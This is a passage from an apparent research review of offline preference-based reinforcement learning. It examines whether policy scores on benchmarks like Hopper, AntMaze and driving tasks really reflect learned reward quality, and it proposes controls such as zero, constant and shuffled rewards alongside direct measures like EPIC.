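| AntMaze | 57 | 59 | 56 | 58 | 56 |
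| Hand tasks | 59 | 53 | 49 | 55 | 54 |

Crowd labels did almost as well as scripted ones, but many of these datasets are poor tests of label quality. On Walker2d medium-expert, all four combinations of labels and reward model scored between 109 and 110, only a few points above IQL with zero rewards. On four of the nine hand datasets, no policy scored above 7, even with the true reward.

On Hopper medium-replay, the Markovian model scored 87.1 with crowd labels and the transformer 22.7, the reverse of the ranking Kim and colleagues found with their own labels. The Markovian model scored 42.8 with a new set of only 100 labels that Yuan, Hao and colleagues collected for random pairs, so the additional labels probably helped on this dataset.

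They also report that crowd labels sometimes did much better than scripted ones with other policy algorithms, and suggest that scripts are short-sighted, but the results are mixed. With TD3BC, which adds an imitation term to an online algorithm, replacing scripted labels with crowd labels raised the transformer's locomotion average from 63 to 72 but lowered the Markovian model's from 75 to 52.

Crowd labels produced higher scores than scripted labels on all five Atari games. The differences on Boxing, Enduro and Pong are well within the variation between runs. The gap was large on Breakout, where crowd labels gave 33.5 points and scripted labels gave 3.0, though the true reward gave 79.9. Yuan, Hao and colleagues suggest that people notice details of play that a simple reward misses. But workers labeling Breakout were told to prefer the clip in which the player scored more, which is close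 to what the script did.

The driving tasks have an advantage over the others because the researchers measured success directly rather than by the reward used in training. That reward had eight parts, and they had adjusted it by hand several times.

| Driving task | Hand-written reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 71% | 55% | 62% |
| Left turn | 53% | 52% | 70% |
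| Avoiding cars that cut in | 85% | 81% | 80% |

The left-turn task provides the strongest evidence for human labels, since the policy trained on them beat the one trained on the hand-written reward by 17 points. But imitating the recorded drives might work about as well. For each task, 800 of the 1,000 drives came from an agent that succeeded 40% to 80% of the time, and the other 200 came from one that succeeded at least 95% of the time. The overall success rate of the recordings is therefore between 51% and 84%, and every result in the table falls roughly within that range. Training a policy with every reward set to zero would have shown how much the labels added.

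### Volunteers and small sets of labels

Shin and colleagues recruited six people for a pilot study of OPRL. One task was to teach the ball in the medium maze to go to the benchmark's goal. Retraining the reward models between questions would have kept participants waiting, so each person labelled 100 random pairs in advance, and OPRL chose 15 of those labels for each run.

With all 600 labels to choose from, OPRL's policy had a return of 122.6, compared with 134.6 for a policy trained on the true reward. Training with zero rewards had given only 34.5 on this maze, so the human labels clearly mattered. OPRL's return was about 87% of the way from a random policy's return to the true-reward policy's, almost exactly the same as with scripted labels. With one person's labels at a time, returns ranged from 114.4 to 122.0.

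The pilot results do not support OPRL's way of choosing pairs. Fifteen labels picked at random from the combined set gave 122.5, and random choice did slightly better on average with individual participants' labels. Shin and colleagues suggest that choosing pairs helps more when there are many to choose from.

Choi and colleagues tested LiRE, their ranked-list method, with labels from one of its developers. They recorded a new dataset of a robot arm pressing a button, and the labeller answered 200 questions for each of three ways of choosing pairs of segments. SeqRank, in the middle column, compares each new segment with an earlier one and builds much shorter lists than LiRE. The table shows success rates in percent.

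| Preference formula | Separate pairs | SeqRank | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 38.0 | 40.9 | 78.3 |
| Linear | 43.3 | 74.1 | 90.7 |

The recordings and the policy algorithm were the same throughout, so the range from 38% to 91% shows that the learned reward made a large difference. The ranking of methods is less certain to hold with other people's answers, because each column depends on a single set of answers from someone who knew the method well. Repeating the training with new seeds doesn't measure how much those answers would vary.

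Studies from 2025 and 2026 still use few human labellers. In *STAIR* (2025), which concerns tasks with several stages, the researchers again did the labelling themselves, giving 20 labels per task in one experiment and 50 in another. In the second, the labellers judged whether two clips showed the same stage, and the researchers shuffled the questions to hide which algorithm had produced them. Rajaram and colleagues reused labels from Kim and colleagues for locomotion and from An, Lee and colleagues for the kitchen tasks. Yang, Hsu and colleagues also took their human labels from earlier work. When papers share labels, any agreement between their results partly reflects the same few people's judgements.

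*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, another recent paper, still relies on scripted labels for its benchmark tests, which start from ten labelled pairs of clips. The method, VOTP, uses a video model trained on recordings of people to measure how similar other clips look to the labelled ones. If one clip in a new pair resembles the winner of a labelled pair and the other resembles the loser, VOTP gives the new pair the same label. The researchers also report that VOTP learned meaningful rewards on real robots with very little human input.

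Zhou and Biyik tried the *Uni-RLHF* crowd labels in a side experiment. They suspect that the labels mix several preferences, which a method designed for a single annotator has trouble representing. If so, the rules and filters did not remove all the differences between workers.

### Flips and other behaviour without a benchmark reward

A stronger test is to train an agent to do something the benchmark does not reward. Kim and colleagues taught Hopper to do two backflips in a single jump with 300 human labels. Unlike their main experiments, this one used online learning. Hopper first explored for 10,000 steps with a reward for trying unfamiliar behaviour. The researchers then labelled 100 pairs of clips, fitted Preference Transformer to the labels, and used it to assign new rewards to all of Hopper's past experience. They did this three times, 10,000 steps apart. An agent with a Markovian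 reward model did not learn the double backflip.

A wrong reward could not easily produce this behaviour. The Hopper agent had no recordings of backflips to imitate, and no pessimistic algorithm kept its policy close to earlier behaviour. Zero rewards would not have favoured any movement over another, and the benchmark's own reward favours moving forward and staying upright. The evidence is videos without a success rate, but two full rotations in one jump are very unlikely to happen by accident.

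Yuan, Hao and colleagues report a similar result with a simulated walker, which learned to do repeated front flips from 200 human labels. This was also online learning, because they collected the labels while the walker trained and refitted the reward model after every 50. In both experiments, people specified a complicated movement through comparisons, but a policy limited to recordings without any flips would probably not have learned to do them.

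The closest offline counterpart is Shin and colleagues' task of circling the open maze. All six participants in the pilot taught the agent to do this, and its paths looked nearly identical to those learned from the researchers' own labels. This makes it less likely that the original result depended on an expert labeller. But all six were asked to teach the same behaviour, so the pilot doesn't show how well OPRL adapts to people who want different things.

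### People as judges of the finished policy

Human judges can assess a policy without using the benchmark's reward. In each of 40 trials, Kim and colleagues watched two AntMaze runs from policies trained on different learned rewards and chose the better run. They hid which reward each policy had used and skipped pairs in which both robots failed equally. They preferred policies trained with Preference Transformer's reward to those trained with the Markovian model's or the LSTM's.

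The judges were again the researchers, who had also provided the labels. Hiding the names prevents open favouritism, but the judges would still apply the standards they had used as labellers. Their choices may also add little to the AntMaze scores, which measure how often the robot reaches the goal. Given those scores, if the two policies succeed independently, only the transformer's robot reaches the goal in about 38% of pairs and only the Markovian model's in about 9%. A judge who looked only at success would therefore favour the transformer by more than four to one in the pairs where only one robot succeeds. Both fail in about 42% of pairs, and the judges would skip many of those. The comparison also did not include policies trained on the true reward or on zeros.

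Yuan, Hao and colleagues asked people to judge how human the simulated walker's movement looked, a quality that has no benchmark formula. Crowdworkers compared clips of the walker on this and four other attributes: speed, stride, leg preference and torso height. A model learned to rate each attribute from 0 to 1, and an offline algorithm trained a policy that takes the desired ratings as an input. The researchers recorded one run at each of three settings for human-like movement (0.1, 0.6 and 1). Five invited judges watched the recordings without knowing the settings. All five correctly picked the most human-like run, and four correctly picked the least human-like.

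This design tests the labels well, because a policy unaffected by them would not be expected to look more human at higher settings. Its weakness is that the judges all watched the same three recorded runs, which would fall in the right order one time in six even if the setting had no systematic effect.

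## What a policy's score shows about the reward it was trained on

Researchers who judge a reward model by its policy's score rely on three premises:

1. The policy gets a high score on the true reward.
2. The score depends on the learned reward, so a reward without the information in the labels would have led to a lower one.
3. A learned reward can raise the score only by capturing what the labeller preferred.

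If all three are true, the reward model captured the preference.

The first premise is a mostly sound measurement, but it depends on the choice of checkpoint. Rajaram and colleagues average the scores across seeds throughout training and report the highest average. They warn that taking each seed's own maximum, as some earlier papers did, can inflate the result. Both methods use the true reward to choose the checkpoint, which an engineer with only recordings could not do.

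The replacement experiments contradict the second premise. ATAC scores over 90 on Hopper medium even when trained with zeros, noise or a reversed reward, so a similar score with a learned reward is no evidence that the reward model works. The premise can be true for one algorithm and false for another on the same dataset, so it needs to be checked for each combination of algorithm and dataset.

The third premise can fail even when the reward matters. Rajaram and colleagues ran an online experiment on Reacher, a simulated jointed arm that has to touch a target. In their preferred examples the arm always moved counter-clockwise, and they added the reward learned from these examples to the task's own reward. The arm then took a counter-clockwise route to a new target, although the clockwise route was shorter and earned more of the task's reward. The learned reward lowered the policy's score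 even though it had captured the preference. Conversely, a reward network that cannot produce negative numbers favours long episodes whatever the labels are, and on Hopper that alone can raise the score.

### Which results the replacement experiments affect

The replacement experiments cover only part of the evidence for Preference Transformer. Kim and colleagues used twelve datasets. Shin and colleagues tested two of them, both from Hopper, and Li and colleagues tested the same two and the two from Walker2d. Neither study tested AntMaze or Robosuite, which account for the other eight.

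The two studies report different results on Hopper medium-replay, probably because they used different algorithms. Shin and colleagues list a degradation of 0% for AWR, while ATAC lost between 24 and 53 points with wrong rewards. With the true reward, AWR's return was 1,045.6, a normalized score of about 33, which is only slightly above the 26.7 that behaviour cloning scored in the later study. AWR's score didn't drop without the true reward because that reward had barely improved it. ATAC scored 101.5 with the true reward, which shows that the recordings contain much better behaviour and that an algorithm able to use the reward can find it.

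Medium-replay data is therefore reasonable for testing a reward model, and half of the locomotion datasets in the Preference Transformer study are medium-replay. The results on the other half, which are medium-expert, are much weaker evidence about the reward model, especially those on Walker2d.

Behaviour cloning gives some indication of how well a policy can do on AntMaze without a reward. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), it scored 0.004 and 0.007 on the two large mazes and 0.000 and 0.115 on the two medium ones, on a scale where the best methods reach about 1 in the smallest maze. IQL scored 0.32 on one large maze and 0.37 and 0.55 on the medium ones. With zero rewards, IQL reduces to cloning, so it would probably score near zero too. In that case, nearly all of Preference Transformer's average of 49.4 on AntMaze came from its learned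 reward.

One reason for caution is that the same table lists scores between 0.75 and 0.88 on these four mazes for a method called ACT. ACT usually stands for action chunking with transformers, an imitation method that predicts a block of actions at a time and normally uses no reward. If it used none here, good imitation can solve these mazes, and the failure of plain cloning is stronger evidence of a weakness in the cloning network than of a need for a reward.

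The other reason is the AntMaze bug. According to *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, the goal in the recordings is chosen at random for every episode, but the simulator always uses the same one. The best policy under the recorded rewards sweeps quickly through all the possible goals, while the best one in the simulator goes straight to the only real goal. Rajaram and colleagues note that with the simulator corrected, leading algorithms score below 12 even with the true reward. The recorded reward is therefore a poor reference on this task. Labellers who favour clips in which the ant heads for the test goal provide information that the recorded rewards lack, so a learned reward could beat the "true" one for that reason alone.

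There is no comparable control for Robosuite. The true reward and the three learned rewards led to similar success rates, and the recordings show people doing the task, so a policy might achieve much of this success by imitating them.

### Better reward models, similar policies

If policy scores measured reward quality, better reward models would produce better policies. Zhou and Biyik measured both, so they could check this. Their method, PreferenceEKF, updates its estimate of the reward network, and the uncertainty of that estimate, after each label. They compared five methods on 12 D4RL tasks covering locomotion, mazes and pen-turning, and gave each method 8 initial labels followed by 60 main ones. The program that produced the labels was designed to get roughly 5% to 15% of them wrong.

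The reward models were judged by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the actual label, averaged over 3,000 new pairs. Guessing gives −0.69, and higher is better. The normalized area under the log-likelihood curve summarised each labelling run. PreferenceEKF led by 0.25 over dropout, which switches off random parts of one network, by 0.21 over a Laplace approximation and by 0.05 over an ensemble of five networks. Its lead of 0.01 over the last method, which samples only the network's final layer, was not statistically significant.

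In a separate test of computing time, the final log-likelihood was −0.26 for PreferenceEKF with 100 sampled models, −0.52 for an ensemble of five networks and −0.72 for dropout with 100 samples. This means they typically assigned the actual label a probability of 0.77, 0.60 and 0.49 respectively, so dropout did slightly worse than guessing. Yet the policies trained on these methods' rewards all had similar average scores. Zhou and Biyik describe this weak link between reward prediction and policy performance as a known pattern in both language models and control.

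Zhou and Biyik also trained policies with every reward set to zero and with the true reward. On most tasks, policies trained on learned rewards scored between these two. The reward therefore had some effect on the score, even though switching between reward models mostly didn't change it. Data that makes the reward irrelevant can't be the whole explanation for that.

Part of the reason may be that log-likelihood penalizes errors that have no effect on the policy. Suppose a model ranks nine pairs in ten correctly, and its total rewards differ by 12 in every pair. It assigns a probability near 1 to its choice each time, so the log-likelihood of the one wrong pair is about −12 and the average is −1.2, much worse than guessing. Dividing every reward by six improves the average to −0.33 without changing the ranking of policies. Zhou and Biyik also normalize the rewards before training the policy,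 which removes differences in scale.

The area under the curve is also larger when a reward model learns quickly, while a policy is trained only on the final reward model. The policy comparison could have missed moderate differences because it used five seeds per task, compared with 12 for the reward models, and averaged over very different tasks.

Rajaram and colleagues deliberately made the preference labels worse by reversing some of them. The table shows how policy scores and the correlation between learned and true rewards changed when they reversed 40% of the labels, for both Preference Transformer and SARA.

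| Dataset | Transformer, score | Transformer, correlation | SARA, score | SARA, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-replay | 74.5 → 58.7 | 0.04 → −0.04 | 84.7 → 65.8 | 0.39 → 0.02 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 89.6 → 53.1 | −0.09 → 0.04 | 80.5 → 83.4 | 0.55 → 0.13 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 74.4 → 61.5 | 0.34 → 0.04 | 78.2 → 68.3 | 0.73 → 0.32 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 109.7 → 93.7 | 0.50 → −0.14 | 108.4 → 109.0 | 0.84 → 0.51 |
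| Kitchen partial | 59.5 → 50.9 | 0.22 → −0.15 | 64.8 → 54.7 | 0.39 → 0.22 |
| Kitchen mixed | 53.3 → 49.5 | 0.01 → −0.24 | 50.5 → 42.7 | 0.06 → 0.02 |

SARA's rewards had a higher correlation with the true reward than the transformer's did in all 24 combinations of dataset and error rate, but its policies scored higher in only 16. On the Kitchen mixed dataset, with 10% of the labels reversed, the transformer's rewards had a correlation of −0.26 with the true reward, but the policy trained on them scored 53.4, compared with 54.0 for a policy trained on the true reward.

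Most scores fell by the time 40% of the labels were wrong, so the labels did have an effect. Smaller error rates leave a lot of information intact. With 20 of 100 labels reversed, correct labels still outnumber wrong ones four to one, and a reward model can learn the right ranking from the majority. With 40 reversed, the ratio is only three to two.

The scores are also noisy. On Hopper medium-replay, the transformer scored 74.5, 86.3, 49.8 and 58.7 as the label error rate rose from 0% to 10%, 20% and 40%. On Hopper medium-expert, the method that trains without a reward model scored 28.9 with 20% of the labels reversed and 55.1 with 40%. More wrong labels can't have helped, so the increases must come from random variation.

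Another experiment by Rajaram and colleagues suggests that a very rough reward is sometimes enough. They trained SARA on labels for Hopper and used it to assign rewards to the Walker2d recordings. To make the data fit, they copied Hopper's single leg into both of Walker2d's, as if the two legs always moved together, which they admit is physically unrealistic. The resulting policy scored only a few points below one trained with Walker2d's own labels. They present this as a transfer of preferences, but it may also mean that any reward that favours staying upright and moving forward works on this dataset, even if it captures little about a good walking gait.

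### Controls that separate the causes

Li and colleagues recommend training every offline algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true one, to separate what it gains by maximizing reward from what it gets from the data. The same advice applies to tests of reward models, where each control removes something different:

| Control | What remains | What it means if the control matches the learned reward |
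|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | The recorded actions | Imitation is enough |
| Zero reward | Imitation and pessimism | Staying within the recordings is enough |
| Positive or negative constant | The same, plus an incentive for longer or shorter episodes | Changing the length of episodes is enough |
| Shuffled labels | The whole reward model, fitted to labels without information | The network's built-in tendencies are enough |
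| Negative of the true reward | All the information, pointing the wrong way | The policy algorithm hardly responds to the reward |

Both positive and negative constant rewards are necessary because tasks differ in whether longer or shorter episodes are better. A positive constant favours a Hopper that stays upright, since falling ends the episode. In a maze where reaching the goal ends the episode, a reward of −1 per step favours reaching it quickly, also without any preference labels.

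A reward trained on shuffled labels is the closest match to one trained on the real labels. Shuffling removes only the connection between segments and judgements, and leaves the network, its initial weights, any limit on its output and the rescaling of its rewards the same. The shuffling has to suit the format of the data. Zhou and Biyik store every pair with the preferred segment second, so all their labels are identical and rearranging them would change nothing. Swapping the two segments in a random half of the pairs avoids this.

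Another test is to reverse every label and train a second policy on the same recordings. The second policy should do the opposite of the one trained on the original labels, as the two spinning CartPole policies did. This test doesn't require a true reward.

All the controls need the same tuning, checkpoint selection rule and treatment of recorded falls as the learned reward. If every reward is zero, the best and worst trajectories have equal returns, so a rescaling formula that divides by the difference between them would divide by zero.

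The controls take a moderate amount of compute. Rajaram and colleagues trained one IQL policy in about three and a half hours on one GPU, so running one control with eight seeds on one dataset would take about 28 hours. Except for shuffled labels, the controls don't depend on the reward model, so one set of runs can be reused for every reward model tested with the same policy algorithm and settings.

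With the controls in place, a natural summary is the share of the available improvement that a learned reward achieves:

share = (J_learned − J_control) / (J_true − J_control).

J is the average true return or score of the policies trained on each reward. J_control should be the highest J among the uninformative controls. The reversed reward is not one of these controls, because it contains all the information about the task and can make the policy score far lower than it would if trained with no reward. Using it as the baseline would make almost any learned reward look good.

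If a policy scores 40 with zeros, 90 with the true reward and 80 with a learned reward, the learned reward's share of the gap between zeros and the true reward is 40/50, or 0.8. On another dataset the three scores are 105, 108 and 107. The learned reward scores only one point below the true one, but its share is 2/3. If the learned score rose or fell by two points through chance, this share would become 1.33 or 0, while the share on the first dataset would become 0.84 or 0.76. When the gap between zeros and the true reward is not clearly larger than the run-to-run variation, the dataset can't test the reward model, and the share is not worth reporting.

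Published results include both cases. On the eight Meta-World replay tasks of Choi and colleagues, the share, computed from average scores, is 0.85 for their ranked-list method and 0.40 for both the Markovian model and Preference Transformer. In Shin and colleagues' OPRL results, the share is 0.93 in the U-shaped maze and about 2 on HalfCheetah medium, where training on a constant reward already scored within 3 points of training on the true reward.

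For Preference Transformer's own locomotion datasets, the nearest available control is IQL trained with zero rewards, which averaged 47.8 in the experiments of Li and colleagues. With this baseline, the transformer's share is 0.98 and the Markovian model's is 0.40. These figures are rough because the control runs came from a different laboratory and had the falls deleted. On Walker2d medium-expert alone, the gap is 1.6 points, which is too small for the share to be meaningful.

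The share can exceed 1 even when the gap is large, because the true reward is not always the easiest to learn from. In Rajaram and colleagues' comparison on Kitchen partial, the policy trained on the true reward scored 44.9, and every reward learned from the original labels led to a higher score. The formula therefore measures how useful a reward is to a particular algorithm, and a value of 1 doesn't mean that the learned reward equals the true one.

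### Measuring the reward without training a policy

Measuring the reward directly avoids the policy algorithm, takes less work, and is sometimes the only option. Zhou and Biyik also tested their reward models on recordings from real robot arms. They paired successful attempts at a task with failed ones and labelled the successful attempt as better. They then compared how well the models predicted the labels of new pairs, without running any policy on the robots.

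Accuracy on held-out labels is the simplest of these measures and needs no true reward, but it requires more labels than most human studies have. If a study holds back 20 of its 100 labels and the model predicts 80% of them correctly, the standard error is 9 percentage points. Mistakes in the held-out labels also limit the accuracy a model can score. Rajaram and colleagues cite a disagreement rate of about 25% between human labellers, and no model can agree with both people when they disagree.

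Accuracy also depends on the choice of pairs. Two random clips from a medium-expert dataset often show one good run and one mediocre run, and a model can rank these correctly without being able to tell a good run from an excellent one. Even a model with perfect accuracy may divide a segment's total reward wrongly among its steps, as the gambling example showed, and the policy algorithm learns from the individual steps.

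Correlating the learned reward with the true reward tests individual steps. This works only on benchmarks, where the true reward is known, and it assumes that the labeller wanted what the benchmark rewards. Rajaram and colleagues argue that this assumption holds for their data because the labellers' instructions closely followed the benchmark's goals. Correlation can mislead in both directions. Potential-based shaping, for example, lowers the correlation but favours the same behaviour. A model that is right about ordinary walking but wrong about the few steps before a fall can have a high correlation, because those steps are a small part of the data, and still produce a bad policy.

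Reward distances try to ignore the differences that don't matter. The best known is EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020. It first converts each reward function R into a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. The added terms cancel any potential-based shaping. If ρ is the correlation between the two standard forms, the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

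EPIC also needs the true reward, and its result depends on how the random states are drawn. Drawing S and S′ independently produces jumps between states that no robot could make, and a network trained on real recordings may give arbitrary rewards for them. This is especially a problem offline, where the recordings cover only a small part of what the robot could do.

All three measures also fail to detect a wrong constant added to the reward at every step, an error that can train a Hopper policy to fall. Subtracting 4 from the true reward at every step leaves the accuracy on equally long segments unchanged, and the correlation with the true reward is exactly 1. EPIC gives a distance of 0, because a constant k becomes k + γk − k − γk = 0 in the standard form. Ignoring the constant is correct for tasks that never end, but not for Hopper. Checking the average reward per step, or comparing the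 learned returns of short and long recordings, would reveal the error.

Direct measures and policy scores are more useful together because they fail in different ways. If a reward model predicts new labels well but the policy trained on it closes little of the gap, the problem may be the reward's level or scale, or the policy algorithm. If the reward model predicts labels no better than chance and the policy still scores well, the labels probably did not produce the score.

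### When insensitivity to the reward is an advantage

Li and colleagues see the same results as good news for people who want a working robot. Good rewards are hard to write or learn, so an algorithm that performs well with a poor one is valuable. They suggest designing datasets so that a policy that stays within the data behaves well, and the reward is used only to adjust it slightly.

They also argue that this could make learning safer, because a pessimistic algorithm could in principle learn from safe examples alone. Reinforcement learning usually needs examples of failure as well as success, and in medicine, for instance, collecting failures would mean harming patients.

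Their SafetyGymnasium experiment tests this idea. Its datasets record two simulated robots, a point and a car, pressing buttons, driving in circles, reaching goals or pushing objects near hazards. ATAC was trained only on the transitions without a safety cost. It still met the cost limit slightly more often than the best specialised algorithms, which were trained on the full data and were given the limit. The next table shows four of the tasks for the point robot, with cost as a multiple of the limit.

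| Task | ATAC, reward | ATAC, cost | Best safety algorithm, reward | Best safety algorithm, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button 1 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 1.35 |
| Goal 1 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Push 1 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Circle 2 | 0.61 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 1.05 |

ATAC met the limit on five of the eight point tasks, but earned less reward than the specialised algorithm on all five, so it may have been safe partly because it did less. The experiment kept the true reward, so it is evidence that deleting unsafe data can produce a safe policy, but not that the policy stays safe when the reward is wrong. The method also needed someone to mark which transitions were unsafe. For preference learning, this suggests that it could be useful to ask people to mark dangerous clips for removal, as well as asking which of two clips is better.

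The disadvantage of pessimism is that it makes a policy less responsive to good rewards as well as bad ones. Li and colleagues say, for example, that a new reward would not easily correct gender or racial bias in a dataset. They advise researchers to document how they collected and cleaned their data, so that others can judge whether it is suitable for training.

This matters especially for preference learning, where labels are the user's only means of changing the behaviour. In the maze with a forbidden region, the labels could make the policy take the ball on a longer route only because some recorded routes avoided the region. If every recorded route had crossed it, a sufficiently pessimistic policy would have crossed it too, however accurately the reward model had learned the preference.
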